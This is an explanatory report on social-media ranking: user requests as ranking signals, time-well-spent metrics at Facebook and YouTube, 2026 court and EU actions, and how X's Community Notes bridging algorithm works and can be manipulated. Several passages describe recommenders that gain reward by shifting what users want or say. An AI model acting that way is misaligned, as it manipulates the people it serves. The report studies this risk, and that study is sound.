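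In the earlier example of X's formula, an angry political post scored 0.397, a guide to filing taxes 0.297 and a friend's holiday photo 0.247. Suppose the user asks for less anger about politics, and v is 0.1 for the political post, 0.8 for the guide and 0.9 for the photo. If w꜀ is 0.1, the political post still comes first, with 0.407. If w꜀ is 0.2, the guide leads with 0.457 and the political post falls to last with 0.417. The effect of a request therefore depends on a weight that the user may not control.

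A large language model could estimate v by reading the request and judging each item, but a platform may have billions of items. Carroll and colleagues avoid this cost through distillation, which means training a cheaper model to imitate an expensive one. One language model wrote requests that film viewers might make, and another judged how well particular films matched them. The researchers used 220,000 of these judgments to train two models that produce vectors, one for the user and request and one for the item:

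v(u,i,r) ≈ f(u,r)ᵀ g(i)

The platform can calculate every item's vector g(i) in advance. For each new request, it then only has to calculate one new vector, f(u,r), and do a quick multiplication. This makes it practical to use the request to gather items as well as to order them, which matters because reordering would not help if the system had gathered only angry posts.

Carroll and colleagues tested the method with 19 users of Letterboxd, a site where people rate films. Each participant looked for films for eight minutes using only genre and decade filters, and for another eight using the filters and a text box for typing requests. On a seven-point scale, the text box raised ratings of control from 4.4 to 5.4, ease of expressing preferences from 3.2 to 6.2 and satisfaction with the recommendations from 4.9 to 5.7. Participants marked 14% of the recommended films as interesting without the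 box and 16% with it, which is not a significant difference. The share they had already seen fell from 15% to 5%.

The participants were film enthusiasts, some of whom the researchers recruited through personal connections, and they could see which version had the new feature. People also look for films deliberately, and it is less clear that someone who opens a social network out of boredom would stop to write a request. Still, the method could help people stick to a considered preference. A user could ask never to see angry political posts, and the system would keep applying that request even when the user was tempted to view them.

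That protection depends on how the company sets w꜀. Platforms usually choose such weights by running experiments on users. If the company keeps whichever weight produces the most engagement, it will probably weaken the effect of requests that reduce engagement, even if users are happy with what those requests do.

### How many people use controls?

Most people don't use the existing controls. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop of 18 experts, including staff from seven major platforms. On most of these platforms, no more than a few percent of users adjusted their rankings in any way other than following accounts. One platform had increased participation up to tenfold through measures such as prompts and more visible buttons.

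Low use of controls doesn't mean that people are content with the defaults. According to an internal document from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, only 0.72% of people chose to hide like counts when they had to opt in. When the counts were hidden by default, 35% left them that way. Neither figure is a good measure of how many people want to see like counts, because leaving a setting unchanged mostly reflects inertia.

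Feedback from the few people who use controls can still improve the feed for others. Facebook found in 2022 that negative reactions were only about 0.5% as common as positive ones. But when it trained a model to predict dislikes and used the predictions in ranking, views of viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%. X's 2026 code gives a predicted tap on "not interested" a large negative weight, which partly offsets how rare such taps are. The code doesn't show how many people use the button or whether they are happier with their feeds afterwards.

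Data from user controls also overrepresent the people who use them, some of whom report or block posts to reduce the posts' reach rather than to improve their own feeds. Surveys avoid much of this problem because the platform can choose at random whom to ask. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used predicted survey answers in ranking. But only a small fraction of users ever see a survey, so a model has to predict everyone else's answers. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for roughly 4% of the variation in actual answers.

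The answers also depend on the wording. Workshop participants had gotten very different answers when they asked users whether they liked a post and whether it was good for the world. Several platforms had tried different wordings to find questions whose answers matched their existing measures of quality. This may be a sensible way to reduce bad content, but if a company picks a question because it gives the expected answers, those answers are weak evidence of what users want.

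### Can a feed change what people say?

Ranking by stated preferences doesn't remove the incentive to influence users. A system that plans ahead and gets reward for favourable answers can get more of it by changing its users so that they give those answers. Bob, who came to want conspiracy theories after seeing one, would ask for more in a survey or a text box as readily as he would click on them.

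Stated preferences may be easier to influence than choices in some respects. In laboratory experiments by Adomavicius and colleagues, false predictions shifted the ratings people gave. The algorithm also affects whom people follow, and following accounts is the control they use most. No experiment appears to have compared how much months of exposure to the same feed change people's stated preferences with how much they change their clicks.

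A request is harder for the system to tamper with if the person made it before the influence began. If Bob had asked to avoid conspiracy theories before he first saw one, his request would have protected him. But a permanent request can keep shaping what people see after their preferences have changed. A platform could let requests expire after some months and ask users to renew them, although by then the feed may have influenced whether they renew.

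### From stated to endorsed preferences

People rarely think much before answering a survey question, so their answers may differ from what they would endorse on reflection. Khambatta and colleagues' question about ideal preferences comes closer to that, because it invites people to set temptation aside. But participants answered it for dozens of articles in a row and learned nothing about the likely effects of reading them. The researchers checked the answers by asking how people felt immediately after reading one article, so they don't know whether anyone would have given the same answers a month later.

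Another approach is to ask users about general values instead of particular posts. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a system that lets users set weights on basic human values and ranks posts by how strongly they express those values. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, users created feeds that reflected the values they wanted and differed substantially from their engagement-based feeds. These results confirm that the controls work as intended, but people can sincerely hold a value and still misjudge what a feed based on it would be like.

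The interviews by Kim and colleagues involved the most deliberation. Participants spent about an hour explaining which values should guide a feed, choosing posts that fit those values, and comparing the result with a feed ranked by engagement. They generally preferred the feed they had made, but it was for a fictional person, and hour-long interviews are impractical to offer to everyone.

In a stricter check, researchers could record what participants want from their feeds, randomly assign them to different feeds for several months, and then show them what they had seen and ask again. If people given different feeds ended up endorsing different things, the feeds would have partly shaped their answers. If most people still wanted what they had originally asked for, whichever feed they had seen, a platform would have better grounds for ranking by those requests.

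Some requests would still be hard to honour. For example, CTRL-Rec would show more dieting videos to a user with an eating disorder who asks for them. A platform that refuses puts its own judgment above the user's stated wishes. That is easier to defend when there is good evidence of harm, as with these videos, than when the company merely thinks its users have poor taste.

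## What happens when platforms measure time well spent instead of time spent?

Few large platforms let users' own requests decide what they see. More often, companies keep ranking by predicted behaviour and look for a better measure of whether a visit benefited the user. Many describe the aim as "time well spent", a phrase Tristan Harris popularised. Harris worked at Google as a design ethicist and in 2013 circulated a slide deck there urging the company to respect people's attention. After leaving, Harris campaigned under the name Time Well Spent. A company's usage figures show no difference between an hour of scrolling that someone regrets and an hour that someone is glad of, and Harris wanted companies to measure that difference.

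In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, adopted the phrase "time well spent". The company said it would favour conversation-starting posts from friends and family over passively consumed videos and news articles, and it called the new goal "meaningful social interactions". According to TechCentral (2018), Zuckerberg expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook and some measures of engagement.

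Later that month, Nieman Lab reported, Zuckerberg said that changes to the service had cut use by about 50 million hours a day, or less than a minute and a half for each of Facebook's two billion monthly users. Facebook had made those changes, such as showing fewer viral videos, in late 2017, so the figure is weak evidence about the effects of the new way of ranking.

### Thirty points for a comment

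In practice, a "meaningful social interaction" on Facebook was a type of engagement. In 2021, The Wall Street Journal published the points Facebook assigned to each interaction, using documents that former employee Frances Haugen had copied. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a share without added text earned 5, and a substantial comment earned 30. The total also depended on whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

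With these points, the friend's holiday photo from the earlier example would score 0.90 (0.30 × 1 + 0.02 × 30) and the angry political post 2.78 (0.08 × 1 + 0.09 × 30). The political post scored about 1.6 times as much as the photo under X's 2026 weights. Here it scores about three times as much, so Facebook's bonus for interactions between friends would have had to more than triple the photo's score to rank it above the post.

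Facebook had some reason to reward comments. Writing one takes effort, and staff from several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that high-effort actions tend to matter more than easy ones for whether users keep coming back. Facebook also had a commercial reason, because comments, likes and shares had declined during 2017, which worried the company, according to the Journal.

But people also put effort into arguments. Facebook's researchers warned, according to the Journal's documents, that misinformation, toxic posts and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Some European political parties told the company that they had begun publishing more attacks because attacks now reached more people. Staff at one Polish party estimated that the share of its posts that were negative had risen from half to 80%. Ordinary experiments miss such changes in what gets published,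 because they change only some users' feeds while everyone still draws on the same supply of posts.

Facebook's own tests give little sign that the change achieved its purpose. In 2018, the company surveyed 100,000 people to compare users who had the new ranking with a random holdout group that had gone six months without it. According to internal documents that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the two groups did not differ in general well-being. In a separate test, the new ranking increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. When Facebook asked users whether the feed showed people who were important to them, the difference was insignificant or barely significant. The well-being result is unsurprising, since even large ranking changes seldom measurably affect well-being. The weak result on the last question is harder to excuse, because the change was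 meant to bring people closer to friends and family.

Facebook then revised the formula piece by piece. In 2020, it stopped rewarding posts about politics and health for the chain of reshares they were likely to set off. That September, it cut the value of an angry reaction to zero, and the Washington Post later reported that this had reduced misinformation without making users less active. In 2021, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts.

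Staff had proposed extending the first of these changes to other subjects. According to an internal memo, the company would not do so if it materially reduced the meaningful social interactions metric. By then, the company used the metric both to rank posts and to help decide whether changes to the ranking could launch. Anyone who thought the metric rewarded the wrong things therefore had to propose a correction that scored well on it.

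### Asking whether a post was worth it

A survey can record what people think of a post after seeing it. Facebook and Instagram have asked users whether a post was worth their time, and YouTube asks viewers to rate videos. The companies train models to predict the answers from features of the post, the user and the user's engagement, then add the predictions to their ranking formulas.

At Cunningham and colleagues' workshop, one platform reported a correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. This is weak, but a platform that can choose from thousands of posts can still use such predictions. Suppose predictions and answers both follow a bell curve, and the feed shows only the 1% of posts with the best predictions. Those predictions average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so the actual answers average about 0.53 above it (0.2 × 2.67), which is noticeably better than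 a random selection. The user would still rate about 30% of the posts below average.

In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted "worth your time" answers in ranking political content, which cut views of misinformation by 12%. This doesn't show that people found their time better spent.

The wording of a survey question limits what platforms can learn from the answers. Workshop participants said that people almost always give a 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and that "worth your time" is too low a bar to separate somewhat worthwhile posts from very worthwhile ones. YouTube has dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives, with "good" as the second-lowest option and "absolutely outstanding" as the highest.

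Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, meaning whether people keep using the service. Not every survey did, and in 2024 Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on the question. Meta's engineers provided some in early 2026. They trained a model for Facebook's short videos on viewers' answers to a question about how well a video matched their interests, and reported gains in engagement, retention and satisfaction. Because all three rose together, Meta didn't have to choose between them, as it might if a survey model made people more satisfied but less active.

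### Scores that ignore the viewer

Platforms also give items quality scores, which are the same for every viewer. Paid raters assign some scores, while others come from a classifier or a simple rule. YouTube predicts whether a video is authoritative and whether it is sensationalist in a tabloid style. LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares knowledge and advice. Facebook has used a website's traffic from outside Facebook as a sign that people value the site.

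A recommender might make someone more likely to click on an item or call it worth their time, but it can't raise the item's quality score by changing the person who sees it. Quality scores therefore offer some protection against preference manipulation, though only for their share of the formula. The protection weakens when a score depends on how people have engaged with the item. Several platforms, for example, count approval from a politically diverse audience as a sign of quality, a method that later sections examine.

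The drawback is that someone other than the user decides what is good. For example, a person who opens LinkedIn for jokes gets career advice. Platforms accept this partly because engagement is a poor guide to quality. In 2019, Facebook found that posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to be low quality by its own internal measure. In 2020, it asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world, and the posts with the widest reach were rated worse than average.

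Outsiders can't easily check how quality relates to engagement by looking at what people see in their feeds. Suppose the two are uncorrelated among all available posts, and a feed shows only posts with a high combined score. A low-quality post then appears only if it is very engaging, so quality and engagement will appear negatively correlated within the feed. Workshop participants took this problem seriously but thought they had enough other evidence of a real conflict, especially for posts about politics and health.

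### What a two-week test misses

Companies usually decide whether to launch a change after an experiment of one or two weeks. They measure later effects by keeping a holdout group on the old version for months or years. Cunningham and colleagues collected the following cases, in which the early and late results were in opposite directions.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranks by clicks and watch time instead of clicks alone | Fewer clicks | Higher retention |
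| YouTube demotes tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time recovered by three months, then rose above the holdout group's |
| Facebook removes some quality terms for a random group of users | Posts viewed up about 0.4% after a month | Less activity after two years |

A company that looked only at the early figures would have kept the tabloid videos and dropped the quality terms. At Facebook, the terms against clickbait and pages that exist mainly to show ads had the largest effect. Users may take a long time to stop trusting a feed, which would explain the delay.

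The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The figures for tabloid videos come from a YouTube executive quoted in a management book, and the two-year result comes from a journalist's book about Facebook. Companies also have more reason to talk about cases where quality helped the business than cases where it didn't. Still, the YouTube and Facebook results are consistent with each other, and several workshop participants believed that many kinds of quality score increase retention.

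Companies can't practically run enough holdouts to set a whole ranking formula, because it can have hundreds of terms and each combination of weights would need a large, long experiment. They can instead look for patterns in existing data, but users who see more of some kind of post differ in other ways from those who see less, and no one has a reliable way to remove the resulting bias.

### Is retention a measure of value?

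Agarwal and colleagues treat return visits as a sign of long-term satisfaction, but ranking by engagement is also good at bringing users back. In the 2020 experiment with chronological feeds, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that users kept on chronological feeds for months or years still returned less than other users.

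The Twitter users whom Milli and colleagues surveyed barely preferred the algorithm's posts to the chronological ones, so these retention results may overstate how much better engagement-based ranking is for people than a chronological feed. The survey may have missed something that people value, such as not having to search for the best posts. But people also return to an app out of habit, or because their friends are there.

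The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists how often users open the app among the indicators of compulsive use that it says TikTok disregarded. A company that counts daily visits would record frequent opening as good retention. Neither interpretation is reliable without asking the users.

Retention is an especially poor guard against preference manipulation because it can expose content that users come to resent but can't expose content they have come to want. A feed that gradually gives someone a taste for conspiracy videos may bring that person back more often, and this would count as a success in a two-year holdout. In this respect, retention is like engagement measured over a longer period. Choosing versions by their results in long holdouts can therefore select for such effects, much like the population-based training that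 Krueger and colleagues studied.

A company could ask both groups at the end of a long holdout whether they were glad of the time they had spent. This would be an improvement, but two platforms that already survey overall satisfaction found that most ranking changes have effects too small to detect. Satisfaction can also mislead. Stray and colleagues note that controls that do nothing may still make users more satisfied.

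### What courts and regulators have asked for

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in a case brought by a woman who said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube at a young age. Damages were $6 million, and Meta's share was $4.2 million, according to DT Next's *Changes to Facebook, Instagram are key part of Meta's $17B settlement*. In June, the judge refused a new trial. CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case* quotes the ruling, which held that Instagram's design features had harmed the plaintiff regardless of the content she saw. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that both companies have appealed.

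The focus on features helped the plaintiff get past Section 230, the federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what users post. It also means the verdict offers little guidance on ranking, because the judge repeatedly told jurors not to consider content, and a ranking formula is a way of choosing content.

In August, Meta reached a settlement with nearly all the US states without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement sets a combined two-hour daily limit on Facebook and Instagram for users under 18, which parents can extend, and blocks their feeds by default between midnight and 6 a.m. (Anadolu Agency, *What will change for teens after Meta's landmark settlement?*). Teenagers can choose a chronological feed, but Meta may keep the algorithms behind its main feeds.

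These terms limit time spent without addressing whether it is well spent. They reduce the incentive to influence some users, since a system can't gain more minutes from a teenager who already reaches the limit every day. But it can still gain minutes from one who uses the apps for 40 minutes. The First Amendment, which protects free speech, may partly explain why the states did not ask for more. In *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, Keller (2026) argues that it bars many of the laws that state legislators have proposed, and that private settlements appear to offer a way around it.

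The European Commission, which enforces the Digital Services Act, has addressed ranking more directly. The Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. In its February findings, the Commission told TikTok to change its recommender and features such as infinite scroll. In July, the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) called for a recommender that is "less engagement-oriented", without specifying what should replace engagement. The Commission went further in its November findings on TikTok's main feed. It suggested that TikTok rely more on users' explicit preferences and stop using viewing time to choose videos, according to Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026).

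All three sets of findings are preliminary, so they don't yet oblige the companies to change anything. The companies can reply, and only a final decision could lead to a fine, which could be up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) reports that TikTok has called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate". Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the July findings against Meta contestable.

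Dropping viewing time would not be enough by itself. YouTube's experience suggests that watch time is a better guide than clicks, so TikTok would lose a signal of some value. If it relied more on comments and shares instead, it would risk repeating what happened at Facebook after 2018. Using explicit preferences, as the Commission suggests, would avoid this if enough users expressed any.

From January 2027, unless a court blocks it, a new California law will bar platforms from giving "addictive feeds" to users under 16. Google, Meta and TikTok sued in November, and IBTimes UK's *Google, Meta and TikTok Sue To Block California Law* (2026) reported no ruling as of 6 November. The law defines an addictive feed as one that uses information about the user or their device to select or prioritize user-generated posts, so it restricts personalization whatever the feed is meant to achieve. It would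 cover a feed that used a teenager's survey answers to find posts worth their time, but apparently not one that showed everyone the most-commented posts in the country.

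## How does Community Notes reward agreement across divides?

Bridging-based ranking favours items approved by people who usually disagree. Several platforms already treat such approval as one sign of quality among others. The best-known use of this method is Community Notes, X's system for adding corrections to misleading posts, which began in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. Meta, TikTok and Google have since built similar systems. Community Notes only chooses which notes appear beneath posts, not which posts people see. But X publishes the algorithm and the ratings, so outsiders can study this way of rewarding content more closely than almost any other.

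### From draft to display

A contributor who thinks a post is misleading writes a note, usually a sentence or two with links to sources. Other contributors rate it "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. The algorithm turns these ratings into a score, and X shows the note to everyone if the score exceeds 0.40, a threshold that has not changed since 2022.

Under rules X updated in March 2025, a qualifying note waits at least 30 minutes while more ratings arrive. The wait can last up to 180 minutes if a separate model predicts that the note will lose its status. After that, new ratings can still hide the note or bring it back, until its status locks after two weeks. The post's author can ask for another review but can't delete the note, and X's staff can't edit it.

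### How the score works

The algorithm uses matrix factorization, a technique that became famous for predicting how viewers would rate films. As Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe it, the predicted rating of note n by rater u is

r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

Here μ is the overall mean, and the rater's intercept, iᵤ, measures how generous the rater generally is. The factors fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive when the rater and note are on the same side of zero and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note's intercept, iₙ, is the approval that remains after accounting for generosity and viewpoint.

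The algorithm infers the scale from who agrees with whom, without labels for who is on the left or the right. On X, the scale mostly corresponds to political orientation.

The calculation can be pictured as plotting each rating of a note against the rater's factor and drawing the best-fitting line. The slope is the note's factor. The line's height at zero, after subtracting the mean and the raters' generosity, is the note's intercept, which measures how much a rater in the middle would like the note. A film service would use the whole formula to predict what a particular viewer will enjoy, but X uses only the intercept, which is the same for everyone.

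Suppose 80 left-wing raters have a factor of +1, 20 right-wing raters have a factor of −1, the overall mean is 0.3 and all raters are equally generous. The left-wing raters rate note A helpful, and the right-wing raters rate it unhelpful. Half the raters on each side rate note B helpful, and the other half rate it somewhat helpful.

| Note | Left's average | Right's average | Overall average | Note factor | Note intercept |
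|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.45 |

For note A, the formula gives 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for left-wing raters and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for right-wing raters. Note A would win a vote based on the overall average, but bridging selects note B because only B's intercept is above 0.40. Adding more left-wing raters who liked A would raise its average but leave its intercept at 0.20.

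This example ignores regularization, a penalty on large parameters that limits the effect of a few ratings. Regularization matters most when only one side has rated a note. If every rater so far has a factor of +1 and rates the note 1, their ratings are 0.7 above the mean. Either an intercept of 0.7 or a factor of 0.7 for the note would explain this difference perfectly. It's impossible to tell from the ratings which is right, because nobody from the other side has rated the note.

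The penalty favors large factors over large intercepts. In the 2022 version, it was 0.15 times the square of each intercept but only 0.03 times the square of each factor, so an intercept added five times as much penalty as an equally large factor. The solution with the lowest penalty here gives the note a factor of about 0.57 and an intercept of about 0.11, far below the threshold. In effect, the algorithm treats one-sided support as partisan until people with other views agree.

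The penalty also makes the test stricter for notes with broad support. If the raters' factors stay fixed, applying the 2022 penalties to the example lowers A's intercept to about 0.17 and B's to about 0.37, so B would narrowly miss the threshold. Wojcik and colleagues chose heavy penalties because they thought showing a bad note did more harm than missing a good one. X now also requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the scale.

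With a single scale, the algorithm can recognize only one kind of divide. A note that splits the old from the young, but not the left from the right, could still earn a high intercept. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by researchers at Stanford and X, warns that if more scales are added, the algorithm might start to reward agreement between people who differ only in their taste in humour or writing style.

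### Do the notes change what people believe and share?

The first evidence came from an April 2022 survey by Twitter's own researchers. Wojcik and colleagues showed Twitter users potentially misleading posts, some with a note that the algorithm had scored highly and some without. People who saw a note were about 26% less likely to agree with the post's claim, and the effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. Nearly 80% of Democrats and almost half of Republicans found the notes helpful.

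An earlier wave of the survey compared the algorithm with a supermajority vote, which selected notes that at least 84% of raters had called helpful. Notes chosen by vote reduced agreement with the misleading claim by 22%, while those chosen by the algorithm reduced it by 41%. Readers also found the algorithm's choices more helpful than the alternatives, by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans. But Wojcik and colleagues used this wave to decide which of several algorithms to adopt, and the best result in such a comparison is usually due partly to chance, so the 26% from the later wave is the safer estimate.

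Twitter also ran a live experiment in which only some users could see the notes. Those users were 25–34% less likely to like or repost posts that had notes.

These figures describe one person's reaction to a post that already has a note. The effect on a post's total spread is smaller. *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) tracked 40,074 posts for which contributors had proposed notes between March and June 2023. About 6,750 eventually displayed a note. The study compared each of these with a combination of posts without displayed notes that had spread in nearly the same way until the note appeared.

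| | Change after the note appeared | Change over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −45.7% | −11.4% |
| Likes | −43.5% | −13.0% |
| Replies | −22.9% | −7.3% |
| Views | −14.0% | −5.7% |

The difference between the columns is due to timing. Judging by the repost figures, about three-quarters of reposts had happened before the note arrived. The comparison isn't a randomized experiment, and posts whose notes win agreement may differ from posts whose notes fail. But when Slaughter and colleagues treated each note as if it had appeared an hour earlier, they found no effect during that hour, which gives the comparison some support.

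None of these studies tests whether the notes are accurate. A persuasive but mistaken note would also have reduced agreement with the post and slowed its spread. The formula does not measure accuracy, and Wojcik and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees a minimum standard of it. *Community Notes Alone Won't Beat Disinformation* (Mündges, 2026) reports that notes linking to fact-checking articles are twice as likely to win agreement, which is some indirect evidence that raters respond to good sources. According to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*, studies have found notes effective against some falsehoods, such as those about vaccines, but notes work best on subjects that already have broad consensus.

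### Few notes, and late ones

Contributors had written 1.85 million notes by January 2025. Selvam and colleagues report that 7.9% of them had the status "helpful" and 4.0% "not helpful". The other 88% were marked "needs more ratings", which can be misleading. Some of those notes had few raters, but others had plenty of ratings and were stuck because their support came from one side.

Successful notes often appear after most people have seen the post. ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) gives a median delay of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and its note. The nonprofit also says that most views and engagement come in a post's first hours, and that the system struggles during high-volume crises. Delays are especially harmful then because people may act on a false claim the same day.

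Elections are also difficult for Community Notes. On 19 October 2026, two weeks before the US midterms, the media watchdog NewsGuard examined 189 posts on X that made false claims about the vote. Only 13 had a note by the next day, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026). One post without a note, which presented a court-ordered extension of voting hours in Dallas as proof of fraud, had stood uncorrected for more than seven months and gathered over 270,000 views. NewsGuard chose posts that matched its own database of false claims, so the sample isn't typical of X as a whole. The count also doesn't separate posts for which nobody wrote a note from posts whose notes failed to win agreement, and only the second group would be evidence against bridging itself.

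X displays a smaller share of political notes than of notes overall. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a 2026 evaluation by an American think tank, found that X displayed 5.7% of human-written political notes, compared with 8.9% of all human-written notes. Wojcik and colleagues foresaw this risk in 2022, because the method needs at least a few people on each side who are willing to agree.

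X could display more notes by lowering the threshold, but ISD suggests that trust in the notes may depend on how selective the system is. A note that right-leaning raters had rejected would do little to persuade right-leaning readers. Mündges objects that the rule lets partisans "hold facts hostage", because a correction can be true whether or not both sides accept it. That objection is strongest in emergencies, when a correct warning that reaches half the public in an hour may be worth more than one that everyone accepts two days later.

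### Meta's version

Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States in 2025 and replaced it with notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It built its system on X's open-source algorithm. The rules in Meta's *Community Notes*, updated in September 2026, are similar to X's. A contributor's ratings count only after the first ten, every note must link to a source, and a published note locks after two weeks. If contributors agree, Meta adds the same note to copies of the post.

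A note on Meta's platforms has no effect on how widely the post can spread, whereas under the old programme Meta could demote posts that fact-checkers had rated false. A misleading post with high engagement therefore keeps its place in the ranking, except to the extent that the note discourages people from sharing it.

Meta published about 900 Community Notes in the first six months, roughly 6% of those that contributors proposed, according to The Decoder's *Meta's own supervisory body warns that Community Notes are no match for AI disinformation*. Critics contrast this with the roughly 35 million Facebook posts in the European Union that Meta labelled over a similar period using fact-checkers' work. That comparison exaggerates the gap because it sets notes against posts, and a single fact-check can cover many posts, but 900 notes is still very few for three platforms as large as Meta's.

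In September 2026, Meta began testing the system in 16 Latin American countries. People there can sign up as contributors, but Meta won't publish their notes or end fact-checking until it is satisfied with the results.

Meta asked its Oversight Board, a body it funds to review its moderation decisions, which countries to leave out when expanding Community Notes. The Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, published in March 2026, found that notes could improve online discussion if there were enough of them, they appeared quickly and Meta protected them from manipulation. It also found serious risks to human rights in repressive states, in some elections and during conflicts and crises.

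Full Fact's *Meta Oversight Board thinks Community Notes are inadequate as a standalone solution* quotes the Board's "serious doubts" that notes could do much about harmful misinformation. One of the Board's reasons was that notes depend on the reliability of the wider information environment. In a country where the state controls most of the news, for example, contributors who otherwise disagree may have learned the same falsehood. Full Fact, a fact-checking charity that gave evidence to the Board, welcomed the opinion. It has an obvious interest in the outcome, but the delays and low numbers it points to are not in dispute.

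### Notes written by AI

Since late 2025, X has allowed AI accounts to write notes, which human contributors then rate as usual. R Street Institute studied the first seven months, from September 2025 to March 2026. Twenty-four AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, or 7.4% of the total. Their monthly output rose from 93 notes in September to 8,109 in February.

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
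| Displayed, as a share of all notes | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Displayed, as a share of notes that reached a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Displayed, as a share of political notes | 15.8% | 5.7% |
| Ratings used per displayed note | 304 | 908 |
| Median time to a verdict | 6.0 hours | 6.3 hours |

R Street Institute concludes that AI notes are higher quality than human notes, but the AI accounts had easier assignments. According to X, AI accounts could at first propose notes only on posts where users had requested one, and only the best performers later gained access to more posts. AI accounts also can't write notes defending a post as "not misleading", which about 18% of human notes do. A fairer test would have AI accounts and people write notes on the same randomly chosen posts.

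The ratings suggest why AI notes win agreement. Raters were less likely to reject AI notes than human notes as argumentative or speculative, and AI notes averaged 2.2 links to sources, compared with 1.4 for human notes. When raters did reject an AI note, the most common complaint, in about half of cases, was that the post didn't need one. Some of these notes corrected jokes, and one correctly identified the origin of a character in a meme that made no factual claim.

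AI accounts produced 13.9% of the notes that X displayed during the period. X has not said who operates them or which models they use. The R Street Institute warns that a few operators could introduce a consistent slant, or that many corrections could disappear at once if a few accounts stopped working. AI notes also depend on the journalists and fact-checkers they cite, so they add little on subjects that nobody has investigated.

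### Coordinated rating

Bridging is harder to manipulate than an ordinary vote, because a thousand accounts from one side add little to a note's intercept. To raise it, a group would have to fake agreement between opponents. Selvam and colleagues simulated how many coordinated ratings that would take. Among recent notes with below-median scores, up to 10.7% could have crossed the threshold with fewer than ten extra ratings. No note that scored low enough to count as "not helpful" could have done so.

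The simulation covered only the core formula. X also looks for accounts whose ratings are suspiciously similar and recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. In response to the study, X added a check that compares a note's score with its score among contributors whom X had asked to rate it. If the two differ too much, the note stays hidden. This makes an attack much harder, since a group can't choose whom X asks.

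Hiding a good note is easier than promoting a bad one, because it only requires disrupting the agreement between the two sides. In the worked example, the two sides count equally, although the left has four times as many raters. Four extra "not helpful" ratings from the right would lower note B's intercept from 0.45 to 0.39 and hide it. The left would need 13 to do the same. In simulations reported in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), hostile raters making up only 5–20% of all raters could suppress the helpful notes they targeted. X's extra checks offer less protection against suppression, because most of them add conditions that a note must meet before it appears.

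People have tried to organize votes against notes on X. Columbia Journalism Review's *Get Noted* (2025) describes a Telegram channel, Shadow of Ezra, whose owner asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote down a note on one of the channel's X posts, which made an unfounded claim that Jacqueline Kennedy had used methamphetamine. The note had earned "helpful" status within about three hours and lost it about a day later. Reporters found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another. They couldn't show that the appeals caused notes to lose their status, since notes also lose it without any campaign.

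A small group can have a large influence without coordinating. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) used X's published code to recalculate which notes would have appeared with different sets of raters. The result often depended on a few dozen very active people, who were more polarized than contributors in general.

X's defenders can reply that outsiders know about these weaknesses only because X publishes its code and, after 48 hours, its ratings. Researchers used the code and ratings to find the faults, and in at least one case X fixed the problem before they published their findings. The same data could help someone plan an attack, but Selvam and colleagues would rather strengthen the defences than hide the data. Meta and TikTok give outsiders no access to their data or algorithms, as *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* points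 out, so outsiders can't tell whether those companies' notes have the same faults.

### Influence that crosses the divide

Bridging weakens the incentive to win over one side by alienating the other. Suppose the author of note B rewrites it to flatter the left. The left's average rises from 0.75 to 1, and the right's falls from 0.75 to 0.5. The overall average would rise from 0.75 to 0.90, so the rewrite would help the note under a simple vote. But the note's intercept stays at 0.45, because the line tilts without rising in the middle. An author also gains nothing by changing the raters, for example by making left-wing readers angrier, if this puts off right-wing readers equally. But this protection depends on the other side's reaction. If the right didn't mind the rewrite, the intercept would rise to about 0.58.

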